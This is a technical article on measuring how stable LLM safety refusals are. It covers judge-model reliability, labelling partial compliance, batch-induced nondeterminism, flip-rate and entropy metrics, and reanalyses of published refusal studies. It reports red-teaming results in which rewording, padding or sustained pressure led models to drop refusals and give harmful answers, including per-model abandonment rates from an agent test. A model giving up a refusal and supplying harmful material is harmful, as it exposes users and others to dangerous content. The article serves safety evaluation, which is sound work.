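The judge usually needs to see the request as well as the answer. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used a judge that saw only the answers, and acknowledges that such labels can't always establish whether a response is correct. The judge labelled each answer three times, following differently worded instructions. The labels agreed with an average kappa of 0.747, but they could share the same errors because they all came from one model.

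Judging every answer against the base prompt also prevents the judge's reaction to a reworded prompt from changing the label. The baseline runs would not detect this effect.

Judges may also refuse to score an answer. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a small Portuguese-language model, found that Claude would not score two of six safety items, whichever model had written the answer. The software averaged the scores for the other four without reporting that two were missing. Testers should count these refusals separately, because the requests that a judge won't handle are likely to be among the most harmful.

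One common safeguard is to use a panel of judge models. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of tests that use malicious-code requests, credible studies now combine judges from different developers, require a set number of them to agree, such as three out of five, and report a reliability statistic with a confidence interval. Models from different developers are less likely to share a bias, including a preference for answers from their own model family. But if there are three possible labels, five judges can split two, two and one, and a person then has to decide.

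Human labels are still the standard for checking model judges, at least on the simpler distinctions. *PsychoSafe* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that people and model judges largely agreed on whether an answer was a refusal. They agreed less on matters of degree, such as how relevant the answer was, and the judges tended to give higher scores than people did. How much help counts as partial compliance is also a matter of degree, so those labels probably need the most human checking.

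### Two labels or three

Many safety tests use only two labels, safe and unsafe. Partial compliance then has to go into one of them, and the choice has a large effect on how stable a model appears. Larsen recalculated the results both ways:

| Labels | Prompts that changed label | Prompts with SSI below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| Partial compliance counted as full compliance | 17.8% | 5.3% |
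| Partial compliance counted as refusal | 11.4% | 4.8% |

These figures also show which outcomes the prompts moved between. Counting partial compliance as full compliance removes the 7.1% of all prompts that moved only between partial and full compliance. Counting it as refusal removes the 13.5% that moved only between refusal and partial compliance. The other varying prompts, 4.3% of the total, had at least one refusal and at least one full compliance among their 20 runs.

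A quarter of prompts changed label, but only about one in 23 received both a refusal and full compliance. Most of the instability involved partial compliance, the label on which the judges agreed least. Of the 4,709 answers that at least one judge labelled partial compliance, both chose that label for only 39%. Changes involving partial compliance can still matter, because an answer can decline and still give away something dangerous.

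Merging labels can raise the judges' agreement without making them more reliable. If partial compliance counts as refusal, the two judges' agreement rises from 89.1% to 94.2%, but kappa falls from 0.62 to 0.55 because almost every answer now has the same label, which raises chance agreement. If partial compliance counts as full compliance, agreement is 92.2% and kappa rises to 0.72. On this evidence, the judges were better at identifying clean refusals than full compliance.

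Although partial compliance counts as a flip, testers should record all three labels and merge them only when calculating results. They can then report both the merged and unmerged results, and readers who would classify partial compliance differently won't need to repeat the test.

Two labels can also combine answers that have nothing to do with harm. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* includes a two-label analysis that groups clarifying questions and safe help with other answers that don't refuse. If a model refuses once and asks what the user means the next time, its behaviour has changed without a safety failure.

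### How the serving software changes answers

At temperature 0, a model should give the same answer every time. In Larsen's study, Llama 3.1 did so across all five runs for 73.4% of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 for 17.6%. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the main cause of the variation is the number of requests a server handles at once. It argues that the usual explanation, that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

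Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from several users together in a batch, and the software may order its sums differently for a large batch than for a small one. The same batch gives the same result each time, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

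The resulting differences in token scores are tiny and usually don't change the output. But when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model writes, and everything after that token may change as well. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that besides batch size, numerical precision, hardware and software settings also make outputs diverge, so a test moved to a different machine may not reproduce exactly.

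#### Do batches change refusals?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether these differences affect refusal decisions. The initial experiment ran three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature 0 and compared their answers to the same prompts under different batch conditions, with ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. The labels assigned by an automatic scorer changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons.

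Kadadekar then read 63 candidate flips by hand and judged only 17 to be genuine. The rest, nearly three-quarters, were scoring errors, such as refusals whose different wording the scorer failed to recognise. The correction reduced the estimated flip rate to about 0.16%. Only one person did the review, so the exact number is uncertain, but a test without human checking would have reported all 63 as flips.

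Reading only the candidate flips can remove false ones but can't add real ones that the scorer missed, so it can only lower the estimated flip rate.

When Kadadekar extended the work to 15 models, changes no longer appeared to be concentrated in safety prompts. Labels changed about as often on safety prompts as on ordinary ones (a ratio of 0.94). Rates for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%, and more answers turned into refusals (159) than the reverse (81). The best predictor of a model's rate was how often its text changed at all between batch conditions (a correlation of 0.91). A tester can therefore screen a model with little effort by comparing texts before labelling anything. This larger study relied on automatic scoring, so its rates may also include many false alarms.

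#### Removing the effect of the batch

Some software offers batch-invariant computation, which arranges sums the same way whatever the batch size. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose labels had changed earlier, selected separately from the 63 that went to manual review, and ran each with and without this option. Labels changed again in 22 of the 55 cases with standard computation, while no label or answer text changed with batch-invariant computation.

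The unchanged text is strong evidence about the cause, because no scoring error could produce it. The evidence comes from only one version of the serving program vLLM, one type of graphics processor and three very small models. Kadadekar chose cases that had already proved sensitive, so 22 out of 55 does not measure how often batches change refusals in general.

Testers who run their own models can switch the option on with a single setting. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes it as a beta feature for recent Nvidia, AMD and Intel processors and lists the models its developers have checked. The list includes three of the four models Larsen tested, but not Gemma 3 12B. The option also works with sampling, so repeating a prompt with the same seed should give the same answer even at a temperature of 0.7.

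Batch-invariant computation makes the model slower. In *LLM-42* (2026), a batch-invariant version of one central operation reached 194 trillion calculations per second, against 527 trillion for the standard version. *LLM-42* suggests that this slowdown may be why providers rarely use such methods for live services. The delay matters less for a refusal test of a few thousand prompts than for a service with millions of users.

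An independent measurement suggests that the serving software and the judge can together produce more flips than Kadadekar's corrected figure. Zhang and colleagues repeated runs at temperature 0 on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only 12% to 58% of answers were identical, and between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed. They treat that range of verdict changes as the limit of their test's resolution, so a difference of one or two percentage points between models would not count as a finding.

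None of these experiments used a frontier model of 2026. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tests agents that use tools over many steps, comes closest to checking a wider range of systems. Repeating the same test cases exposed further failures in every model, including those that did well on a single run. Because a case counts as failed if any run fails, the number of failed cases could not have fallen with more runs, but it could have stayed the same for the strongest models, and it rose for them too. Agents make many decisions in each run, so the size of the effect may not carry over to single refusals.

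### Measuring and reporting the baseline

A tester should send each unchanged base prompt as many times as there are reworded versions of it. With 20 rewordings, that means 20 repeats of the original, which doubles the number of runs. Equal numbers matter most for the flipped-prompt share, because it rises with the number of runs. If the budget doesn't allow that many, using fewer rewordings is better than skipping the repeats of the original.

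The tester should run the original and reworded prompts in one randomly mixed sequence, with the same model version, temperature, answer length and added instructions. If all the originals run on Monday and all the rewordings on Tuesday, a busier server or an unannounced update could look like an effect of wording. Random mixing is especially important with commercial models, because an outside tester can't control which requests the server processes together or see what software is running.

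The right serving setup depends on the purpose of the test. Batch-invariant computation is better for isolating the effect of wording because it removes one source of noise. A test meant to estimate how a product will behave should use the same software, batch sizes and temperature as the live service, as Kadadekar recommends. A baseline of zero at temperature 0 is easy to obtain, but it is weak evidence of how a product will behave at temperature 1.

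People should then check the candidate flips from both sets, without knowing which set an answer came from. Checking only the reworded runs would remove false flips from only one side of the comparison. They should also read a random sample of the answers that the judge labelled as refusals, since a lenient judge can miss flips. Larsen's two judges disagreed in this way about 940 answers.

In a hypothetical example, a tester has 50 base prompts, each with 20 rewordings and 20 unchanged repeats, and compares every run with its base prompt's reference outcome.

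| | Reworded prompts | Unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Flips according to the judge | 70 (7.0%) | 40 (4.0%) |
| Flips after human checking | 55 (5.5%) | 22 (2.2%) |

The flip rate is 5.5% and the baseline is 2.2%, so rewording added 3.3 percentage points. If the tester had reported only the judge's 7.0%, readers would have attributed more than twice the actual effect to rewording. The report should give both rates, not just the difference, because a model with rates of 5.5% and 2.2% needs different work from one with rates of 23.3% and 20%.

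It should also give the two rates for each type of request. Answers on some subjects are unstable even without rewording, as they were for copyright in Larsen's study, so an overall baseline would be too low for those subjects and too high for the rest. Readers also need to know the temperature, the serving software, the judge and its instructions, the treatment of partial compliance, and the number of unlabelled answers.

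## Calculating flip rates

Once the answers have labels, the tester can count the flips. Published flip rates look alike but can differ in what counts as a change and in the denominator, which may be the number of runs, the number of prompts or another model's score. The name comes from research on image recognition, where it meant something slightly different.

### From photographs to refusals

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to know how often an image classifier, a program that names the object in a photograph, gives a new answer when the photograph changes slightly. They built a collection called ImageNet-P, in which each photograph starts a sequence of more than 30 frames. There are ten kinds of change, such as brightening, tilting and added noise. For each kind, the flip probability is the share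 of frames whose label differs from that of the frame before:

flip probability = (frames whose label differs from the previous frame's) / (m × (n − 1))

Here m is the number of sequences and n is the number of frames in each. The formula uses n − 1 because the first frame has nothing before it.

The noisy frames don't form a progression, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compared each of them with the clean photograph instead of the previous frame. The choice affects the result. If six frames are labeled cat, cat, dog, dog, dog, cat, two of the five later frames differ from the one before, but three differ from the first. Rewordings of a prompt have no natural order either, so a refusal test compares each run with the reference outcome for the base prompt.

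Some kinds of change are harder to handle than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich put them on one scale by dividing each flip probability by that of AlexNet, an older classifier. They called the result the flip rate. A classifier called ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on rescaled images, against 23.53% for AlexNet, so its flip rate was 66%. On brightened images its flip probability was only about 3.8%, but its flip rate was higher, at 78%, because AlexNet also rarely flipped on those images. A flip rate defined this way exceeds 100% when a classifier flips more often than AlexNet.

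Heverin, Larsen and Kadadekar all use the name "flip rate" without dividing by a reference model's result. There is no agreed reference model for refusals, and a ratio would not show how often harmful answers occur. Heverin's flip rate is what Hendrycks and Dietterich call a flip probability.

### Which way the outcome flipped

In ImageNet-P, any change of label counts as a flip, whether or not the new label is correct. In a refusal test, the direction of the flip matters. A flip from refusal to compliance may give a user harmful material, while a flip from compliance to refusal is an improvement if the request is harmful and a false refusal if it is harmless. A flip rate that combines both directions can therefore rise while the model becomes safer.

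*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), a paper on model updates, separates flips by direction. A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong, and a positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of all cases. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses this rate to check whether a model that learns to decline unanswerable questions also loses correct answers it used to give.

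A tester can divide the number of flips by the number of all cases, as the negative flip rate does, or by only the number of cases that the model first refused. *BLINDSPOT* uses the second method for its post-refusal failure rate, the share of initial refusals that an agent later abandons under continued pressure. GPT-4o initially refused 57% of the adversarial tasks and later abandoned more than a quarter of those refusals, or over 14% of all tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 initially refused 76% and abandoned 8% of those refusals, or about 6% of all tasks. The post-refusal failure rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, and 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures show how well refusals last through a long interaction, which differs from testing whether they change when a single request is reworded or repeated.

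Comparing overall refusal rates can miss flips, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) padded 100 harmless prompts with neutral filler text. With the longest padding, the model refused 54% of them, the same as without padding, yet 16 prompts had changed outcome, eight in each direction. When the researchers attached a blank image that took up about as many tokens as that padding, 33 prompts changed from an answer to a refusal compared with the padded text, and only one changed the other way.

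Zhang and colleagues tested these splits with McNemar's test, which leaves out prompts whose outcome did not change and calculates how likely coin tosses would be to split the rest at least as unevenly. A split of eight to eight gives no evidence of an effect (p = 1.00). A split of 33 to one would occur by chance about four times in a billion.

The direction of flips can be informative even when they are too rare to change the refusal rate much. Kadadekar varied which other requests shared a batch with the test prompts and detected no overall effect, but 28 of the 31 flips went in the unsafe direction. In the larger comparison of 15 models, most flips went towards refusal, so the direction depends on the models and the test. Kadadekar recommends reporting rare directional flips separately from the overall result.

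There is also a mathematical reason to keep the directions apart. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, study whether AI systems that make clinical decisions change them when only the description of the patient's background changes. Their formula works for refusals too. Let p₀ be the chance that the model answers the original prompt and p₁ the chance that it answers the reworded one. If the tester runs each once and counts a change in either direction, the expected flip rate is:

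p₀(1 − p₁) + p₁(1 − p₀)

Suppose the model answers the original half the time and the rewording 90% of the time. The expected flip rate is 50%. But two runs of the unchanged original would also differ 50% of the time, so a two-way count would miss that the rewording nearly doubled the chance of an answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, in general, the two-way rate exceeds the average rate at which each version disagrees with itself by only (p₁ − p₀)², where p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the model answers the original and the rewording. A shift of ten percentage points therefore raises the two-way rate only one point above that average.

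A one-way count avoids this problem. If the reference outcome is always refusal, every run that gives an answer counts as a flip. The flip rate in the example is then 50% for the unchanged prompt and 90% for the rewording, which shows the full difference of 40 points.

Some researchers reduce noise by taking a majority vote across repeated runs before counting flips. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) runs each moral dilemma several times with and without a persuasive addition, and compares the most common choices. It reports an overall flip rate and a rate for flips in the direction of the persuasion. Majority voting is suitable for measuring what a model tends to choose, but in a refusal test it would count a prompt that the model answers in 40% of runs as a refusal.

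### Four rates from one set of runs

For prompts that the model refused at first, the two basic measures are:

flip rate = (runs that end in partial or full compliance) / (all runs with a label)

flipped-prompt share = (base prompts with at least one flip) / (all base prompts)

The tester can also calculate the flip rate for one perturbation family or one type of request by using only the runs that belong to it. Here is an invented test with four base prompts and ten rewordings of each, five from each of two families:

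| Base prompt | Type of request | Flips with role framing | Flips with conditional framing | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Threatening text | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 60% |
| B | Threatening text | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| C | Code | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 10% |
| D | Code | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| All | | 4 of 20 (20%) | 3 of 20 (15%) | 17.5% |

The flip rate is 7 in 40, or 17.5%, and the flipped-prompt share is 2 in 4, or 50%. By type, the flip rate is 30% for threatening text and 5% for code. All four role-framing flips came from prompt A, so role framing's apparent advantage over conditional framing depends on a single prompt. A rate for a family or type should therefore be reported with the number of base prompts tested and the number that flipped.

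When some runs are missing, the tester can either pool the remaining runs or calculate a rate for each prompt and average the rates. Pooling gives more weight to prompts with more runs, so the two methods agree if every prompt has the same number. The choice makes no practical difference when one answer in 1,650 is blank, as Heverin had for GPT-4.1, but it would matter if a judge refused to label most of the answers to the worst prompts.

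A type of request with a high flip rate may still account for few of the flips. If Heverin used the smallest numbers of prompts that fit the published rates, one for ransomware text and three for keylogger code, these two types together accounted for 9 of GPT-4o's 71 flips, and the other 62 came from the group of other or mixed requests. That group gets little attention in the paper.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two measures for models that answer questions about images. The instance flip rate is the share of altered images that change the answer, and image vulnerability is the share of original images with at least one alteration that changes the answer. These names are clearer than the usual ones in refusal research, where "flip rate" can mean either measure. But the instance flip rate counts a change the same way whether the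 new answer is right or wrong. In the paper's tests, shifting the images sideways turned 694 correct answers into wrong ones and 618 wrong answers into correct ones.

### Why the flipped-prompt share grows with the number of runs

Suppose each run of a prompt has the same chance p of a flip, whatever happened in the other runs. The chance that one run does not flip is 1 − p. The chance that none of N runs flips is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one flip is:

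1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula produced the growing failure counts for the invented Model A, which had a 5% chance of failing on every run. As the tester adds runs, the flip rate stays at p, apart from random variation, while the flipped-prompt share can only stay the same or rise. Two shares are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of runs per prompt.

Experiments by Wani and colleagues show how misleading the comparison can be. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, eight sideways shifts of each image but only one rescaled version.

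| Change to the image | Versions of each image | Flip rate | Images with at least one flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways shift | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Rotation | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Rescaling | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |

The last column shows that shifting an image is twice as disruptive as rescaling it and about as disruptive as rotating it, but shifting is the least disruptive of the three by flip rate. The two measures are the same by definition when there is a single version per image.

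To compare a test that used 25 rewordings with one that used ten, a tester can draw ten of the 25 at random for each prompt, calculate the share of prompts that flip, and average the results over many repeated draws. Scaling the shorter test up is less reliable, because the formula assumes that all prompts have the same chance of flipping. In the image experiment, eight shifts with a 6.2% chance each would have affected 40% of the images under that assumption, but they affected only 16.8%.

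### How concentrated Heverin's flips are

Heverin's results fall short of the formula in the same way. GPT-4o flipped in 71 of 1,625 runs, a rate of 4.37%, with 25 rewordings of each of 65 base prompts. If every run had had that chance, the expected flipped-prompt share would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.0437)^25 = 67%

That is about 44 prompts, while the published share of 27.7% corresponds to 18. For GPT-4.1, which had 87 flips in 1,649 runs, the formula gives 74%, or 49 of the 66 prompts, but the actual figure was 31.8%, or 21 prompts. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large.

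Differences between the rewordings can't explain these gaps either. If each family supplied five of the 25 rewordings, and a single family caused every flip and worked equally well on all the prompts, about 71% of the prompts would be expected to flip GPT-4o at least once. That is even further from the actual 28%. The base prompts themselves must have differed. Eighteen prompts produced all of GPT-4o's flips, almost four each on average, while the other 47 produced none in 1,175 runs. GPT-4o was much closer to the invented Model B, with its fixed list of failures, than to Model A.

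This affects how to read Heverin's statement that the differences between types of request were "not driven by a small number of fragile prompts". The regression behind it adjusts the margins of error because runs of the same prompt resemble each other, but it doesn't change how unevenly the flips are distributed across prompts. The difference between types may be real, but the statement would be wrong as a description of flips in general, because a minority of fragile prompts accounts for all of them.

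Flips in other decisions by AI models are similarly concentrated. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tests the effect of compressing a model by storing its numbers with fewer digits. For one model, the questions on which the original had been less than 70% confident made up 16.3% of the set but accounted for between 86% and 100% of the flips, depending on the compression method. This result fits the idea that flips come mainly from cases close to a decision boundary, although these flips did not involve refusals. But one heavily compressed version also flipped on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original had been at least 90% confident.

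### What concentration does to precision

If the flips come from a minority of prompts, the tester learns less from another run of the same prompt than from a run of a new one. A model that has refused 24 rewordings of a prompt will probably refuse the 25th. The within-prompt correlation, ρ, measures how alike runs of the same prompt are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different prompts, and 1 if every run of a prompt ends the same way.

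Heverin doesn't report this correlation, so the estimate below derives it from two published results for GPT-4o, the flip rate (4.37%) and the flipped-prompt share (27.7%). It uses a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own chance of flipping and assumes these chances follow a flexible curve called a beta distribution.

The curve has two parameters, a and b. The average flip rate is a / (a + b), so this has to equal 0.0437. The chance that a prompt has no flips in 25 runs is a product of 25 fractions:

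b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + 24)/(a + b + 24)

This has to equal 47/65, or 0.723, the share of prompts without a flip. Trying different values shows that a ≈ 0.137 and b ≈ 3.00 satisfy both conditions. The correlation follows directly:

ρ = 1 / (a + b + 1) = 1 / 4.13 ≈ 0.24

A run of a randomly chosen prompt has a 4.4% chance of flipping. If the tester knows that one run of that prompt flipped, the next run has about a 28% chance of flipping.

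The design effect converts the correlation into a loss of information. With n runs of each prompt, it is:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ = 1 + 24 × 0.242 ≈ 6.8

Dividing the 1,625 runs by the design effect of 6.8 gives about 240. The experiment therefore estimates how often GPT-4o flips on prompts of this kind about as precisely as 240 runs would if each used a different base prompt. The same steps for GPT-4.1 give a correlation of 0.25, a design effect of 7.0 and the equivalent of about 235 independent runs.

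The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval treats all 1,625 runs as independent and puts GPT-4o's flip rate between 3.4% and 5.4%. Multiplying the margin by about 2.6, the square root of the design effect, widens the interval to between 1.8% and 7.0%. The wider interval is the right one for claims about similar requests that the tester did not try. For claims about only those 65 prompts, the narrow interval is good enough because the differences between the prompts add no uncertainty.

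The figure of 240 depends on the assumed curve, because the published totals don't show how the 71 flips were divided among the 18 prompts. The split could have been almost even, with 17 prompts flipping four times each and one flipping three times. At the other extreme, two prompts could have flipped on all 25 runs, one on six, and the other 15 once each. Comparing the variance between prompts in each case with the variance expected from independent runs gives design effects of about 3 and 18, so the runs were worth between about 90 and 530 independent ones. A list of the number of flips for each of the 65 base prompts would remove the need to assume a curve.

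The fitted curve also shows how the flipped-prompt share would grow if the flips were concentrated to this degree:

| Runs of each prompt | Expected share if all prompts had the same chance | Expected share with the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 10 | 36% | 19% |
| 25 | 67% | 28% |
| 100 | 99% | 40% |

The last row is only a rough guide because it extends the curve well beyond Heverin's data. Concentration slows the growth of the flipped-prompt share but doesn't stop it, so the share still depends on the length of the test.

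Extra runs improve the precision of the flip rate much less. At a correlation of 0.24, 25 runs of a prompt give as much precision as 3.7 independent runs, and 100 runs give as much as 4.0. More runs of the same prompt cannot raise this number much above four, so the tester needs more base prompts to narrow the interval further.

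## Calculating the entropy of refusal decisions

The flip rate and the flipped-prompt share together showed that a minority of base prompts produced all of GPT-4o's flips. Entropy can show the same concentration only if the tester calculates it separately for each prompt. Heverin compares the two models using entropy calculated from all the runs pooled together, which adds no information beyond the refusal and compliance rates.

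### Entropy with two outcomes

Entropy is the average surprise of an outcome. The American mathematician Claude Shannon introduced it in 1948 in his theory of communication. The surprise of an outcome with probability p is log₂(1/p) bits. An outcome that is sure to happen has zero surprise, one with a 50% chance has one bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit.

Take a model that refuses a prompt in 95% of runs and answers it in the other 5%. A refusal is barely surprising, at log₂(1/0.95) = 0.074 bits, while an answer has a surprise of log₂(1/0.05) = 4.32 bits. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives the entropy:

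0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32 = 0.286 bits

The general formula, for outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The minus sign is there because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. An outcome that never occurs adds nothing.

| Chance that the model answers | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.081 |
| 5% | 0.286 |
| 10% | 0.469 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 95% | 0.286 |
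| 100% | 0 |

Entropy isn't proportional to the failure rate. Raising the rate from 0% to 1% adds 0.081 bits, nearly three times as much as raising it from 40% to 50%. Halving a failure rate of 10% lowers entropy by only 39%. A model with 20% less entropy than another therefore doesn't necessarily fail 20% less often.

### Refusal Boundary Entropy

Refusal Boundary Entropy (RBE) is Heverin's name for the entropy of outcomes in a neighbourhood, which is a base prompt together with all its perturbed versions. The three possible outcomes are refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. If 25 runs produce 20 refusals, two partial compliances and three full compliances, the shares are 0.80, 0.08 and 0.12, and the RBE is 0.258 + 0.292 + 0.367 ≈ 0.916 bits.

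With three outcomes, entropy is highest when each has a share of one-third. The maximum is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, and dividing by it gives a normalised value between 0 and 1:

normalised RBE = RBE / log₂ 3

The example has a normalised RBE of 0.916 / 1.585 = 0.58.

Normalising makes the scale easier to read, but the result then depends on how many labels the judge can use. A prompt with 95% refusals, 5% full compliance and no partial compliance has an entropy of 0.286 bits whether the judge has two labels or three. After normalising, the value is 0.286 with two labels and 0.181 with three, although the model's behaviour is the same. Testers should report the value in bits and state the number of labels.

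The idea of using entropy this way is older than Heverin's study. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, wanted to help software developers whose programs use a language model to sort text into categories, such as questions by the kind of answer they ask for. They reworded the instructions and recorded how often the model chose each category for the same text. They defined the model's sensitivity on that text as the normalised entropy of its choices:

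sensitivity = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) / ln C

Here p(y) is the average probability of category y over the rewordings, and C is the number of categories. The natural logarithm gives the same result as log₂ because the base cancels out. Normalised per-prompt RBE is the same calculation with refusal outcomes instead of categories. Errica and colleagues used 30 wordings, including the original, at temperature 0, and found that adding more changed the results little. For a whole dataset, they averaged the sensitivities of individual texts instead of pooling all the predictions.

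Errica and colleagues also ranked questions by sensitivity for Llama 3 70B, and the ten highest all asked for a date. The instructions did not specify which category dates belonged to. The model sorted these ten questions correctly 51% of the time across the 30 wordings, and adding one sentence about dates raised that to 86%. A tester can similarly rank harmful prompts by entropy and check whether the highest-ranked ones share a subject.

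Sensitivity appeals to those developers because they can use it to find trouble spots without first labelling the data with the right categories. That advantage mostly disappears in a refusal test, because the tester already knows that the model should refuse plainly harmful prompts. Ranking those prompts by flip rate is better, because it also puts the ones that the model always answers at the top. Entropy is more useful for requests of middling harm, like those in Gondil's set, where reasonable people may disagree about whether the model should refuse.

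### What Heverin's pooled values contain

Heverin reports a pooled RBE of 0.293 bits for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. The normalised values are 0.185 and 0.218. A reader can reproduce all four from the published outcome rates alone. The table shows how many runs had each outcome and how much each outcome adds to the entropy.

| Outcome | GPT-4o runs | GPT-4o bits | GPT-4.1 runs | GPT-4.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
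| Refusal | 1,554 | 0.062 | 1,562 | 0.074 |
| Partial compliance | 16 | 0.066 | 28 | 0.100 |
| Full compliance | 55 | 0.165 | 59 | 0.172 |
| Total | 1,625 | 0.293 | 1,649 | 0.346 |

The pooled entropy doesn't depend on which base prompt or perturbation produced each outcome, so randomly shuffling the 1,625 outcomes among the 65 prompts would leave it at 0.293. Readers also can't recover the outcome rates from the entropy, because many different sets of rates give the same value.

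Heverin interprets GPT-4o's lower entropy as a sign that it enforces refusals more tightly. The refusal rates support this, but the entropy adds no further evidence because it is calculated from the same rates. Most of the entropy gap, 0.034 of 0.053 bits, comes from GPT-4.1's 12 additional partial compliances. If all 28 of GPT-4.1's partial compliances had been full compliances, its pooled entropy would have dropped to 0.298 bits, almost the same as GPT-4o's, even though it would have disclosed more.

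Heverin also calculated RBE for each base prompt, which gives information about individual prompts. The median was zero for both models, but this also follows from a figure already in the paper. More than two-thirds of the prompts never flipped, and a prompt that never flips has an entropy of zero. Heverin adds that GPT-4.1 had a higher mean and maximum than GPT-4o, but the paper doesn't give these values, from which readers could have learned something new.

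### Splitting the total between and within prompts

Pooled and per-prompt entropy are related by an exact rule:

pooled entropy = mean per-prompt entropy + mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the outcome. It is zero if every prompt has the same mix of outcomes, and it equals the pooled entropy if the prompt completely determines the outcome. The rule assumes an equal number of runs for each prompt. Otherwise, the tester has to weight each prompt's entropy by its number of runs.

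Three hypothetical models show what the split adds. Each is given 100 prompts, answers in 5% of all runs, and has a pooled entropy of 0.286 bits.

| Where the failures occur | Mean per-prompt entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 prompts, in 5% of runs | 0.286 | 0 |
| 10 prompts, in 50% of runs | 0.100 | 0.186 |
| 5 prompts, in every run | 0 | 0.286 |

In the middle row, each of the ten unstable prompts has an entropy of one bit and the other 90 have none, so the mean is 10/100 = 0.1 bits. The top and bottom rows show Models A and B from the comparison of two models with the same score.

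A model can have low per-prompt entropy and still be unsafe. The bottom model has a mean entropy of zero, the best possible score for stability, yet it answers five harmful requests every time a user asks. A developer who tracked only mean entropy would see an improvement if the middle model began answering its ten unstable prompts on every run. The mean would fall from 0.1 to 0, but the failure rate would double from 5% to 10%.

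If partial and full compliance count as one outcome, Heverin's published totals limit how GPT-4o's pooled entropy of 0.259 bits can divide between mutual information and mean per-prompt entropy. The mean per-prompt entropy is 0.174 bits if the 18 prompts that flipped shared the 71 flips as evenly as possible, and 0.068 bits if they shared them as unevenly as possible. Mutual information, the part the prompt explains, is therefore between a third and three-quarters of the pooled entropy. This range is too wide to show whether GPT-4o's failures were mostly predictable from the prompt.

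#### Separating wording from sampling

The same rule applies within a single neighbourhood, whose entropy equals the average entropy of its wordings plus the mutual information between wording and outcome. The average measures the randomness that remains when the wording is fixed, and the mutual information measures how much the wording affects the outcome.

If a base prompt has 20 rewordings and half of all runs end in refusal, the neighbourhood has an entropy of one bit. The model might always refuse ten of the wordings and always answer the other ten, in which case all of the entropy comes from wording. Or it might refuse every wording half the time, in which case none of the entropy does. If each wording is sent only once, as in Heverin's design, both models can produce the same results.

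Errica and colleagues separate these two sources of variation. They call the entropy of a model's answers to one fixed prompt output uncertainty, and they ran their rewordings at temperature 0 so that sampling would add little to sensitivity. In a refusal test, running every wording several times would fully separate the two sources. An approach that needs fewer runs is to calculate the entropy of repeated runs of the unchanged prompt and report it beside the entropy of the reworded ones. The difference between them is only a rough guide to the effect of wording, because a rewording that makes the model comply every time changes its decisions but lowers the entropy.

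### Direction and severity

Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which outcome each share belongs to. A prompt with one full compliance and 24 refusals has an entropy of 0.242 bits, and so does a prompt with 24 full compliances and one refusal. Entropy is zero whether the model fully complies every time or refuses every time.

| Refusal | Partial compliance | Full compliance | Entropy (bits) | Flip rate |
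|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 0.242 | 4% |
| 24 | 0 | 1 | 0.242 | 4% |
| 1 | 0 | 24 | 0.242 | 96% |
| 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 100% |

The second and third rows also show that entropy doesn't measure severity. A vague hint and a complete set of instructions count the same, and in these rows the flip rate doesn't distinguish them either. Only the separate shares of partial and full compliance show the difference.

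A fall in entropy can mean that a model has become safer or that it has become more reliably harmful. A two-way flip rate has the same weakness.

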